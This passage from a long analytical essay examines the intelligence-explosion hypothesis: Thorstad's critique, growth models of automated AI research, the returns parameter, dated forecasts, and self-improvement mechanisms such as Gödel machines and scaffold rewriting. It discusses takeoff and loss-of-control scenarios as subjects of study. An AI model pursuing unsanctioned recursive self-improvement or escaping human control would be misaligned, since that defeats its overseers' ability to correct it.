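The strongest reply accepts that ideas get harder to find. In the earlier example, the company's AI researchers doubled in number with each doubling of efficiency, but each doubling needed four times as much research as the one before. If each instead needs one and a half times as much, twice as many researchers will finish it in three quarters of the time the last one took. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes nine and the one after that a little under seven, so an endless series of doublings fits into four years. Growth is explosive even though returns diminish at every step. On these assumptions, growth speeds up if the research needed rises by less than a factor of two per doubling, and slows down if it rises by more.

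In Thorstad's own example, the research needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Capacity doubled about twenty-one times in that period under Moore's law, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Better chips did not produce more chip researchers, so companies had to hire them, which is why chip progress didn't explode. The example shows that ideas get harder to find, but not whether they get harder quickly enough to stop a loop in which the product does the research. Ideas might get harder to find much faster in AI software than in chips, and that has to be measured.

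Thorstad seems to have missed this point at least once. A commenter on Nicholas Kruus's summary of the paper quotes a post on Thorstad's blog claiming that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace must steadily slow, even when AI systems do all the research. As the commenter notes, that doesn't follow, and the paper itself avoids the mistake.

Economists have models with the same structure. In the comments on Riley Harris's summary, another commenter cites work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) in which growth is hyperbolic despite strong diminishing returns to innovation. Such growth requires that AI can do most economically useful tasks and that people can turn economic output into more AI workers. The reply, apparently from Thorstad himself, is that he never treated diminishing returns as a decisive obstacle in his paper. He listed them as one reason for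 doubt and then looked for an argument strong enough to overcome it. He also insists that a singularity in the economy is separate from one in machine intelligence.

The first half of that answer is fair. The second half is less satisfactory, because the economic models provide what Thorstad found missing in Chalmers and Bostrom, a reason why growth might speed up while the work gets harder. The models show how a research effort made up of machines could keep accelerating, though not that a single machine would become a thousand times more intelligent than a person. A defender of the intelligence explosion who starts from these models has less need of a scale for intelligence.

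The same commenter complains that Thorstad conflates a takeoff that is over in days with one that is hyperbolic but slow. His definition does cover both. It requires growth to be sustained and to end with machines orders of magnitude beyond us, and he takes Bostrom's forecasts of minutes to years as typical. Thorstad does not attack the view that AI research will accelerate over a decade and then level off somewhat above the human level.

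Readers of Kruus's summary questioned the word "sustained", and one asked why an intelligence explosion would need to last more than a few days. Someone, again apparently Thorstad, replied that without sustained growth the result would be like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader answered that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents, whatever happens to growth afterwards.

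This exchange is closer to the real disagreement than most of the argument about curves. Thorstad measures an intelligence explosion by how far machines surpass us, while the reader asks only whether they surpass us at all. Most of Thorstad's five reasons concern what happens over many rounds of improvement, so they lose their force on the reader's measure. Thorstad himself writes that diminishing returns may not much threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge.

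Recent defenders have moved in the same direction. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. According to its abstract, the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend, though the paper also defends the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model. The speaker at *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an event at the AI & Humanity Lab in Hong Kong, concedes more. In the event's abstract, the speaker calls the most extreme takeoffs "highly improbable" and defends only the idea that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

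The weak version is a reasonable worry, but it is a different claim from Good's, which was that the intelligence of man would be left far behind. If a company's systems made three years of progress in one year and then slowed down, the weak version would be true, but there would have been no intelligence explosion. People who defend the weak version deserve credit for making a claim that fits the evidence better, but they shouldn't then describe it in the dramatic terms of the strong one.

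A commenter under Harris's summary also objects to Thorstad's method, asking what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would convince him. The question is a good one because a sceptic who cannot say what would change his mind has the same fault as a prophet. Thorstad partly answers it by inviting defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows a consistent exponential rise. He writes that so far nobody has.

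Thorstad asked for a measure that rises exponentially, and a candidate has since appeared. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each would take a skilled person. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models could manage tasks of a little under an hour in early 2025, and that the latest ones can manage more than a working day. Thorstad could still object that task length is a poor stand-in for intelligence, or that the gains came from a huge increase in computing. But task length fits his description much better than chess ratings do.

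### The charge of prophecy

Thorstad treats the singularity as a hypothesis short of evidence. Other critics are more interested in why people believe it anyway.

In *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compare belief in the singularity with belief in miracles. Both concern momentous events that nobody has seen and that are far off in time. They find that believers in the singularity have neither proof nor observational evidence. They conclude that these believers are fideists, people who hold a belief on faith, but expressly decline to conclude that the singularity won't happen.

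It is unfair to accuse every believer of relying on faith. Chalmers wrote out his premises so that people could reject them one at a time, and Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. Defenders have also given reasons for thinking that machines can match us and that minds better than ours are possible. The charge is more accurate when applied to the claim that the gains will hold up round after round, for which defenders offer fewer reasons, often with as much confidence.

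In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compares popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both he finds a present world full of suffering and limits, a perfect world about to replace it, and human beings who receive new and better bodies to live there. Passages that fit this pattern are easy to find. Thorstad quotes Kurzweil's 2005 promise that technology will "ultimately turn even death into a soluble problem", and the young Yudkowsky, who in 2001 called reaching the singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life".

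The reply is that a claim can resemble a religious story and still be true. A physicist who warned in 1940 of a weapon that could burn a city in an instant would have sounded like the Book of Revelation, and would have been right. The warning would have been credible because physicists could describe the chain reaction.

Even so, the resemblance is a reason for care. A story that people have found gripping for two thousand years will spread faster than its evidence warrants, and its believers may lose track of which parts they have checked. One sign of this is that the predicted outcome stays the same while the proposed causes change. Vinge listed four different causes for one event. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) observes that accounts of the singularity disagree on its causes, its consequences, its timing, and whether the superintelligence would be a machine or an altered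 human. Several independent causes can make an outcome more likely if each has some support of its own. But if a writer replaces one cause with another without becoming any less sure of the outcome, it is fair to ask what that confidence is based on.

The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann described a related habit in *If and Then* (2007), an essay about the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer starts a sentence by supposing that a certain technology became available, and ends it with a consequence that needs our attention now. The "if" is then forgotten, and everyone discusses how to manage something that nobody has shown will happen. It is easy to write such sentences about the singularity. One could write, for example, that if a machine could redesign itself, it might escape our control within days, so governments must decide today who will control it.

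Belief in an intelligence explosion can influence real decisions. Thorstad mentions companies that offer to preserve people's brains in the hope that later technology can revive them digitally. Some of these procedures are fatal. A person who expects superintelligence soon might reasonably choose one while still alive, but someone who expects slower progress would find it absurd to die for that chance. He also thinks that the hypothesis helped move charitable money from global health towards preventing catastrophes caused by AI.

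But people can prepare for a possibility without treating it as a fact, as they do when they insure their houses against fire. A 5 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman machines would justify a great deal of preparation, as long as the estimate had some basis. Nordmann's criticism applies where nobody states the probability, or where someone states it at the start but it has no effect on the rest of the argument.

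### Dated predictions

Prophecies are usually vague about time. Several believers in the singularity have, to their credit, given dates.

In his 1965 paper, Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1993 Vinge wrote that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly said that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and he puts the singularity at 2045, when he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

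Newer forecasts have shorter deadlines. The Hindustan Times article reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement. In November 2026 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI systems as good as the best humans at AI research were "a couple of months away", as quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

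| Forecaster | What was to happen, and when | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023; a surprise if it came after 2030 | First date missed on the natural reading; outer date still ahead |
| Kurzweil | AI that can do everything a human can by 2029; the singularity by 2045 | Not yet due |
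| Clark, 2026 | 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that can build its successor alone | Not yet due |
| Patel, 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within months; as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | First part due in early 2027 |

Good's forecast was far off, but he said only "more probable than not", and a single failure is little evidence against a probability. Vinge's forecast is harder to judge. No machine in 2023 had superhuman intelligence in his sense, but he predicted "the technological means" to create it, and an admirer could argue that the chips and training methods of 2023 will turn out to have been the means. A forecast worded that way can be defended whatever happens. Still, for a prediction made before most people had used the web, it may turn out to have been off by a fairly small margin.

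Estimates of how accurate Kurzweil's predictions have been vary widely depending on who scores them. In 2010 he rated his own predictions 86 per cent accurate. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates were much lower.

The missed dates are evidence that Good and Vinge misjudged how hard it would be to build the first machine, but they are very little evidence about what it would do next. Events have not yet tested the claim that the self-improvement loop, once running, would lead to an explosion. Citing the missed dates as proof that there will be no explosion is much the same mistake as citing rapid recent progress as proof that there will be one.

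### What the "self" is, and who profits

In November 2026, Eryk Salvaggio asked in Tech Policy Press what "self" would do the improving that people awaiting recursive self-improvement expect.

Salvaggio argues that recent gains come largely from training on tasks whose answers a program can check automatically, such as coding and mathematics. This makes models much better at those tasks, but not necessarily at the rest of research, such as deciding what is worth trying. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, feeding the sound back until it becomes a howl. He thinks a loop needs a source of variety, but today's AI agents are many copies of one model.

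He supports this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, and the human researchers then graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but were bad at choosing hypotheses, using feedback, and recognising that an approach had failed and they should start again.

The vocabulary of self-improvement makes such limits easy to miss. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, criticises terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" for lumping together very different ambitions. It sorts the work by what the system improves and by how much of the loop still involves people. A model that revises its own answer improves one output, while one that trains on its own data changes its later behaviour. Neither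 decides what research to do, and only a model that does comes near what Good imagined.

Kirk-Giannini answers the point about copies in the comments on *Rebooting the Singularity*. He imagines a talented researcher called Ava and a machine that can duplicate her. The copies start with the same ideas and background, but people can retrain and think of new things, so he expects each copy to add about as much as the first, whereas a company that hires would soon run out of people as good as Ava. His critic accepts this for a few copies but doubts it for thousands, because they would all share Ava's blind spots.

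Both sides are guessing, and how fast the loop could run depends partly on which guess is right. Kirk-Giannini assumes a system as flexible as Ava. The experiment that Salvaggio cites suggests that the agents of mid-2026 were not that flexible, at least in the parts of research that require changing one's mind, but it cannot show that later agents won't be. An explosion doesn't really need a "self", because each system would only have to do the work that produces the next, even if the two had nothing in common. Salvaggio usefully asks which work that is, which amounts to asking for a mechanism, as Thorstad does.

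He also points to the money involved. His article appeared the week Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Persona's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark* reports that the company later briefly passed $2 trillion, in the largest share launch in history. Investors will pay more for a company that is about to set off an intelligence explosion than for one that sells a very good coding assistant. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, had already argued more broadly that the singularity is a metaphysical desire that helps corporations establish themselves as the centre of social authority.

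OpenAI has drawn the same suspicion. When Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", some readers accused him of shameless hype, according to Today Headline's *AI that can modify and improve its own code is here*. In the same post, he explained that he meant people using AI to help with AI research, a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. That is a much weaker claim than the headline one, which spreads more widely.

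Yet commercial interest is a poor guide to what these people believe. The Hindustan Times article raises the cynical reading of Anthropic's call in June 2026 for an option to slow AI development, since a market leader would be glad if its rivals stopped. But it adds that the company's leaders have worried about uncontrolled AI for years and seem sincere. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account. The incentives also conflict. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post written in a personal capacity, an OpenAI employee calls talk of recursive self-improvement "dramatically oversimplified" and fears that it will lead to rules against using AI to improve AI.

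A person's motive for making a claim cannot make it false. I. J. Good had no AI company to promote in 1965, but his argument would be just as strong if he had, because anyone can check its steps.

Motive does matter when the evidence is a company's word. In November 2026 METR published a report, commissioned by Anthropic, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. As Salvaggio notes, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. That may well be the true reason, but readers outside the company cannot check the redacted evidence. They have to decide how far to trust the report when a firm two weeks away from selling its shares withheld the most important support for it.

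## The restated argument: AI systems as a growing research workforce

Thorstad and Salvaggio both wanted to know what work would turn one AI system into a better one. The usual answer now is the work that people already do at AI companies. In Good's account, a single machine designs its successor, and in Yudkowsky's, it rewrites its own code. In the newer account, a company runs many copies of an AI system as research staff. The copies propose changes to training methods, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. Their findings let the company run more copies, or better ones, on the chips it already owns.

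*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divides this mechanism into two parts. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge a company's research workforce. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper concentrates on the software loop because it runs faster than the loops that involve chips.

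### Once round the loop

A company might have AI systems that can do every research job its human staff used to do, and enough chips to run a thousand of these AI researchers at once.

1. The AI researchers test possible changes and find some that halve the computing needed to run a model of their own ability.
2. Algorithmic efficiency has therefore doubled.
3. The same chips can now run two thousand AI researchers.
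4. The two thousand look for the next improvements, and find them sooner than the thousand would have.

The company could also use its gains to get better researchers instead of more of them. If the staff find a way to train models with less compute, the company can train a more capable one on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example of each choice. OpenAI mostly chose quantity when it followed GPT-3.5 with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo, and quality when it built GPT-4.

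Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's chips can generate, about 10 trillion a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.

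That estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems, and that none of that power is used to serve customers. The first assumption could easily be wrong. As Forethought points out, the earliest systems to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

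Chan and colleagues argue that a workforce of millions of AI systems would probably speed up research as soon as it started. Their reason is that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a company with ten times as many researchers might not have enough chips for them all, whereas one that lost nine tenths of its researchers would have chips to spare.

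A jump in speed is different from self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought guesses that full automation might cut the time efficiency takes to double from about six months to one or two months. If the doubling time then stayed constant, progress would be much faster than today but would not keep accelerating.

### The equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research adds to a stock of ideas:

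dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which in models of AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, which is raised to the power λ. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. Whether growth speeds up depends on λ and β.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them work on the same thing or get in one another's way. If thousands of copies shared the same blind spots, as Kirk-Giannini's critic feared, λ would be lower.

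The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time technology doubles. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), AI researchers have already used up easy ideas such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

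As long as β is above 0, growth slows unless somebody keeps adding researchers. In Jones's account of the wider economy, a growing population supplied them. In an AI company that has automated its research, better algorithms can supply them instead. The amount of labour is then the computing that the company gives to its AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

L = C × A

Doubling either the chips or the efficiency doubles the workforce. Substituting this for L in Jones's equation gives

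dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the company gets no new chips, C stays fixed and only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If the two are equal, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI systems do all the research. With λ at 0.8, for instance, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 23 per cent if β is 0.5, but lowers it by about 19 per cent if β is 1.1.

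Cunningham and colleagues get the same condition by adding the strengths of two feedback loops. In the first, existing efficiency directly affects the search for new improvements, with a strength of 1 − β in this simple case. In the second, it affects the search through the AI systems that do the searching, with a strength of λ. Acceleration requires the two strengths to total more than 1.

The equation also helps clear up a confusion in the argument over Bostrom. His curve rose faster than an exponential only if recalcitrance fell, and Thorstad replied that research has been getting harder. But Bostrom counted the effort needed for each unit of improvement, while economists count the effort needed for each doubling. Suppose going from 2 to 4 takes one and a half times as much research as going from 1 to 2. The second doubling covers twice as many units, so each unit takes only three quarters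 as much research, and recalcitrance has fallen even though ideas have become harder to find by the economists' measure.

The same is true of chips, where each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before but added twice as many transistors. Thorstad's evidence therefore doesn't show that recalcitrance rose. If λ is 1, Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance corresponds to a β of 1, and any β below 1 gives falling recalcitrance and accelerating growth.

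### The returns parameter

Most recent papers combine the two exponents into the returns parameter, r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. This relationship also applies to human researchers, so economists can try to estimate r before anyone has automated AI research. Their estimates so far fall on both sides of 1.

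From here on, r means the ratio λ/β, but some authors use the letter differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities equal 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a rule for the length of successive doublings. If λ is 1 and a shortage of chips for experiments does not slow research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 0.89 times as long when r is 1.2, and 1.35 times when r is 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go as follows.

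| Efficiency rises to | Months taken if r = 1.2 | Months taken if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the starting level | 6 | 6 |
| 4 times | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| 8 times | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| 16 times | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| 32 times | 3.8 | 19.7 |
| Total | 24.1 | 59.3 |

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much research as the one before, which is below the break-even factor of two, but when r is 0.7 it takes about 2.7 times as much, which is above it.

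If the first column continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after about 55 months, provided it met Ord's condition that the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Progress can still be large when r is below 1. Forethought describes a case in which r is 0.7 but the initial jump in speed has already cut the first doubling of efficiency to a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year, even though progress slows throughout.

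The pace also depends on λ, not just r. If r is 1.2 but duplicated effort reduces λ to 0.5, successive doublings take 6, 5.7, 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8 months, so progress still accelerates, but only gently.

Davidson and Houlden also account for the computing that experiments need by adding an exponent, α, for how much research output depends on labour as opposed to experiments. This changes the returns parameter to λα/β. With an α of 0.5, an r of 1.2 would become 0.6. A company with plenty of AI researchers but too few chips for their experiments could therefore see progress slow down where the simpler equation predicts acceleration.

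### Where the model came from

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the idea of letting AI labour grow with technology to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who used it in 1985, although the AI workers in his equations sped up Moore's law. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the economic literature began in 2017, when Philippe Aghion and his co-authors derived conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or explode. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an early formal model of how AI progress could take off, covering chip research and spending on computing as well as software.

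Two years later, in Forethought's paper on the software loop, Davidson and Daniel Eth examined what would happen if the hardware stayed the same. Davidson and Houlden then added the initial jump in speed and an upper limit on how good software can get. In their model, r falls with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) places AI research within a wider economy, where progress in one field helps others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of other sectors leads growth to a mathematical singularity within six years.

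Davidson wrote or co-wrote all four of these works since 2023, and he and Eth both co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be. Work by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues is a somewhat more independent check, but it also starts from Jones's equation.

Human population growth is a partial precedent. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that the growth rate of the world's population had risen over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the population itself. In his model, more people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology supports more people. That loop stopped speeding up when richer families began to have fewer children, because better technology no longer led to more people. An AI company could similarly weaken its own loop by using its efficiency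 gains to serve more customers instead of running more AI researchers.

### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

The step L = C × A assumes that researchers' contributions add up, so that enough weak researchers are as good as one strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, because a thousand people who would never have thought of an idea alone may not think of it together.

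Tadepalli therefore replaces the single measure A with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much of that work they can do with a given amount of computing. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and more of one cannot make up for too little of the other.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do eventually limit how much research the company can do. If AI systems can do half the tasks, the company can never do more than about six times as much research as its people could do alone, however many AI researchers it runs. If they can do nine tenths, the limit rises to more than 350 times. Both figures depend on the value Tadepalli uses for how well extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same AI labour over more and more tasks, and its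 research output stops growing.

This improves on the simple equation, partly because it does not require full automation. People can keep doing some of the work forever, as long as their share shrinks quickly enough. But Tadepalli leaves out the computing needed to run experiments and train new models, so the condition covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

Chan and colleagues recognise the same difficulty. In their supplement they assume that a gain in capability is worth a proportionate number of extra researchers, which they call "potentially questionable". They add that if many mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, capability gains might be worth more than their model allows, and r might be higher than the estimates.

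Ord thinks that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion", because the AI researchers grow in number but not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But he says the task of modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains.

### Who believes it, and how firmly

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. People from competing companies signed it alongside academics who have warned about those companies' work. They describe an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility but never as a certainty.

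They name four frictions that could prevent an intelligence explosion. They think the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion, although the data are limited and the models simple. They call the evidence on computing mixed, and expect the shortage of training data to vary between fields. They have only indirect evidence that fast automation could overcome the problem of tasks that are hard to automate, and no direct evidence on slow processes such as long training runs. If r stayed at the historical estimates they use and no bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1, and that AI does not yet contribute enough to research to set off an explosion.

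Researchers who have estimated how likely this is put the odds close to even. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent. Its estimates are higher for the slower loops, at about 65 per cent for the loop through chip design and 80 per cent for the loop through chip production. Davidson and Houlden think it about 60 per cent likely that software progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump, at least for a while, but they call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. An explosion happens in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. These estimates depend heavily on judgement and shared assumptions, but they are all much less certain than Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

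Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

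Interviewees who believed it could happen often doubted how far it would go. Technical reasons for scepticism about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One company researcher expected automation to arrive gradually and thought it would look like "increasing the labor supply", which matches the workforce picture.

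Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People on each side suspected that the other's surroundings had shaped its view. A company researcher said that colleagues had seen earlier objections turn out to be false, and an academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked looking like a crackpot. Sceptics replied that companies need to impress investors. All of this may be true, so the split is weak evidence for either side.

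The sample was also small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through professional contacts or recommendations. The interviewers defined automated AI research loosely, as systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. Someone could expect such systems and still think that λ is well below β. The interviews show that many people close to the work take the loop seriously, but they are weak evidence about how strong it is.

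### The six questions again

The workforce version gives a more definite answer to each of the six questions than Good did.

| Question | The workforce version |
|---|---|
| What are the parts? | AI researchers, the chips they run on, and the algorithms they improve |
| What does each part do? | The AI researchers do the research that people at AI companies now do; better algorithms let the same chips run more or better researchers |
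| When does the process start? | At full automation or, for Tadepalli, earlier if AI systems take over the remaining tasks fast enough |
| How fast does it run? | With enough computing for experiments, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last |
| What stops it? | Ideas that get harder to find too quickly, too little computing or data, tasks that AI cannot do, or an upper limit on software |
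| What would count against it? | A measured r below 1, or a growing AI workforce without faster progress |

The largest gains are in the last three rows, which Good left empty. Economists can now search the records of human research for the measured values that Bostrom's formula lacked, and a company could check whether doubling its AI workforce speeds up its results. The answer on speed is still incomplete, because the equation has no term for how long one turn of the loop takes.

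The second row has improved less. Davidson and Houlden admit that their model contains no "gears-level analysis" of how AI systems would improve software, such as whether they would design new algorithms or generate better training data. The equation treats research as a single quantity, L, as if choosing a promising experiment and writing the code for it were the same kind of work. The omission is more forgivable than it was in Good's argument, because human research already produces better AI systems. But a defender of the workforce version still has to explain how AI systems would become able to do all of that research, including the parts that the interviewed researchers expected to be hardest.

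## How a system could come to improve itself

Yampolskiy (2015) says computer scientists have dreamed of software that improves itself since the field began. Good did not have to explain where this ability would come from, because he started with a machine that already had it. But defenders of the workforce version have to explain how systems that cannot do AI research become able to do it.

Researchers have proposed four ways AI could come to improve itself. A program might rewrite itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. It might instead rewrite the code around a language model and keep whatever scores better on a test. AI models might take over parts of the research used to build their successors. Or the ability to improve AI might build up task by task while people do the remaining work, so that no single system ever acquires it.

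### Rewriting by proof

The most exact design is the Gödel machine, a program that may change any part of its own code, including the part that looks for changes. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described it in *Gödel Machines*, a 2003 technical report. The machine starts with a problem-solving method, which can be a poor one, and a list of axioms. According to *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's survey of the history and prospects of AI, the axioms describe the machine's hardware, its original software, whatever its makers know about its surroundings, and a goal. The user writes the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score.

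A proof searcher then works through pairs, each containing new code and a proof that switching to it would raise the expected score. When it finds a valid pair, the machine rewrites itself. The machine could instead keep searching, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for a better option. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can never get stuck with a small gain that blocks a larger one.

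On paper this is a mechanism, with named parts and a rule for when each one acts, but it lacks a useful rate of improvement. Schmidhuber's claim that the search is optimally efficient applies to the long run. Results of that type ignore constant factors, which can be so large that the machine never finds anything in practice.

The guarantee also covers only changes whose value the machine can prove. Schmidhuber argued in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. He may be right, but people hardly ever look for provable improvements to AI; they try something and see whether it works. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code. The tool should help, but it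 may confuse a system whose model learned to work in another way, and nobody can prove from axioms which will happen. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version of Schmidhuber's machine remained out of reach until capable language models arrived, and the systems people then built mostly did without the proofs.

A system that requires proof that its successor is safe faces a further difficulty. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. Now suppose the action is to build a faster agent that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The original agent cannot check all of the faster agent's actions in advance. If it could, there would be no reason to build the faster agent. So it needs a general assurance that any action those axioms prove safe really is safe.

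Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules out this general assurance. A consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so the axioms would weaken with each successor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, a reference page on an online forum where much of this work appeared, calls the problem the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" means that each agent in the chain passes its standards on to the next, like identical tiles on a floor.

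Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would pass on their standards. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches what it calls basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

The Löbian obstacle matters to anyone who wants a guarantee about the hundredth system in a chain, but it doesn't limit how capable machines can become. People can build the chain without a guarantee. AI companies have never proved that their next model will be better than the last, or safe, and instead rely on training and testing it.

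### Rewriting the code around a model

A language model by itself only produces text. To use it for larger tasks, people write a program around it, often called a scaffold, that determines what to ask the model, how many times to ask, and what to do with the answers. Since the scaffold is ordinary code and language models can write code, a model can work on its own scaffold.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each improver by how well it improved programs for a practice task, which was to detect a hidden rule in ten-bit strings when some examples were mislabeled.

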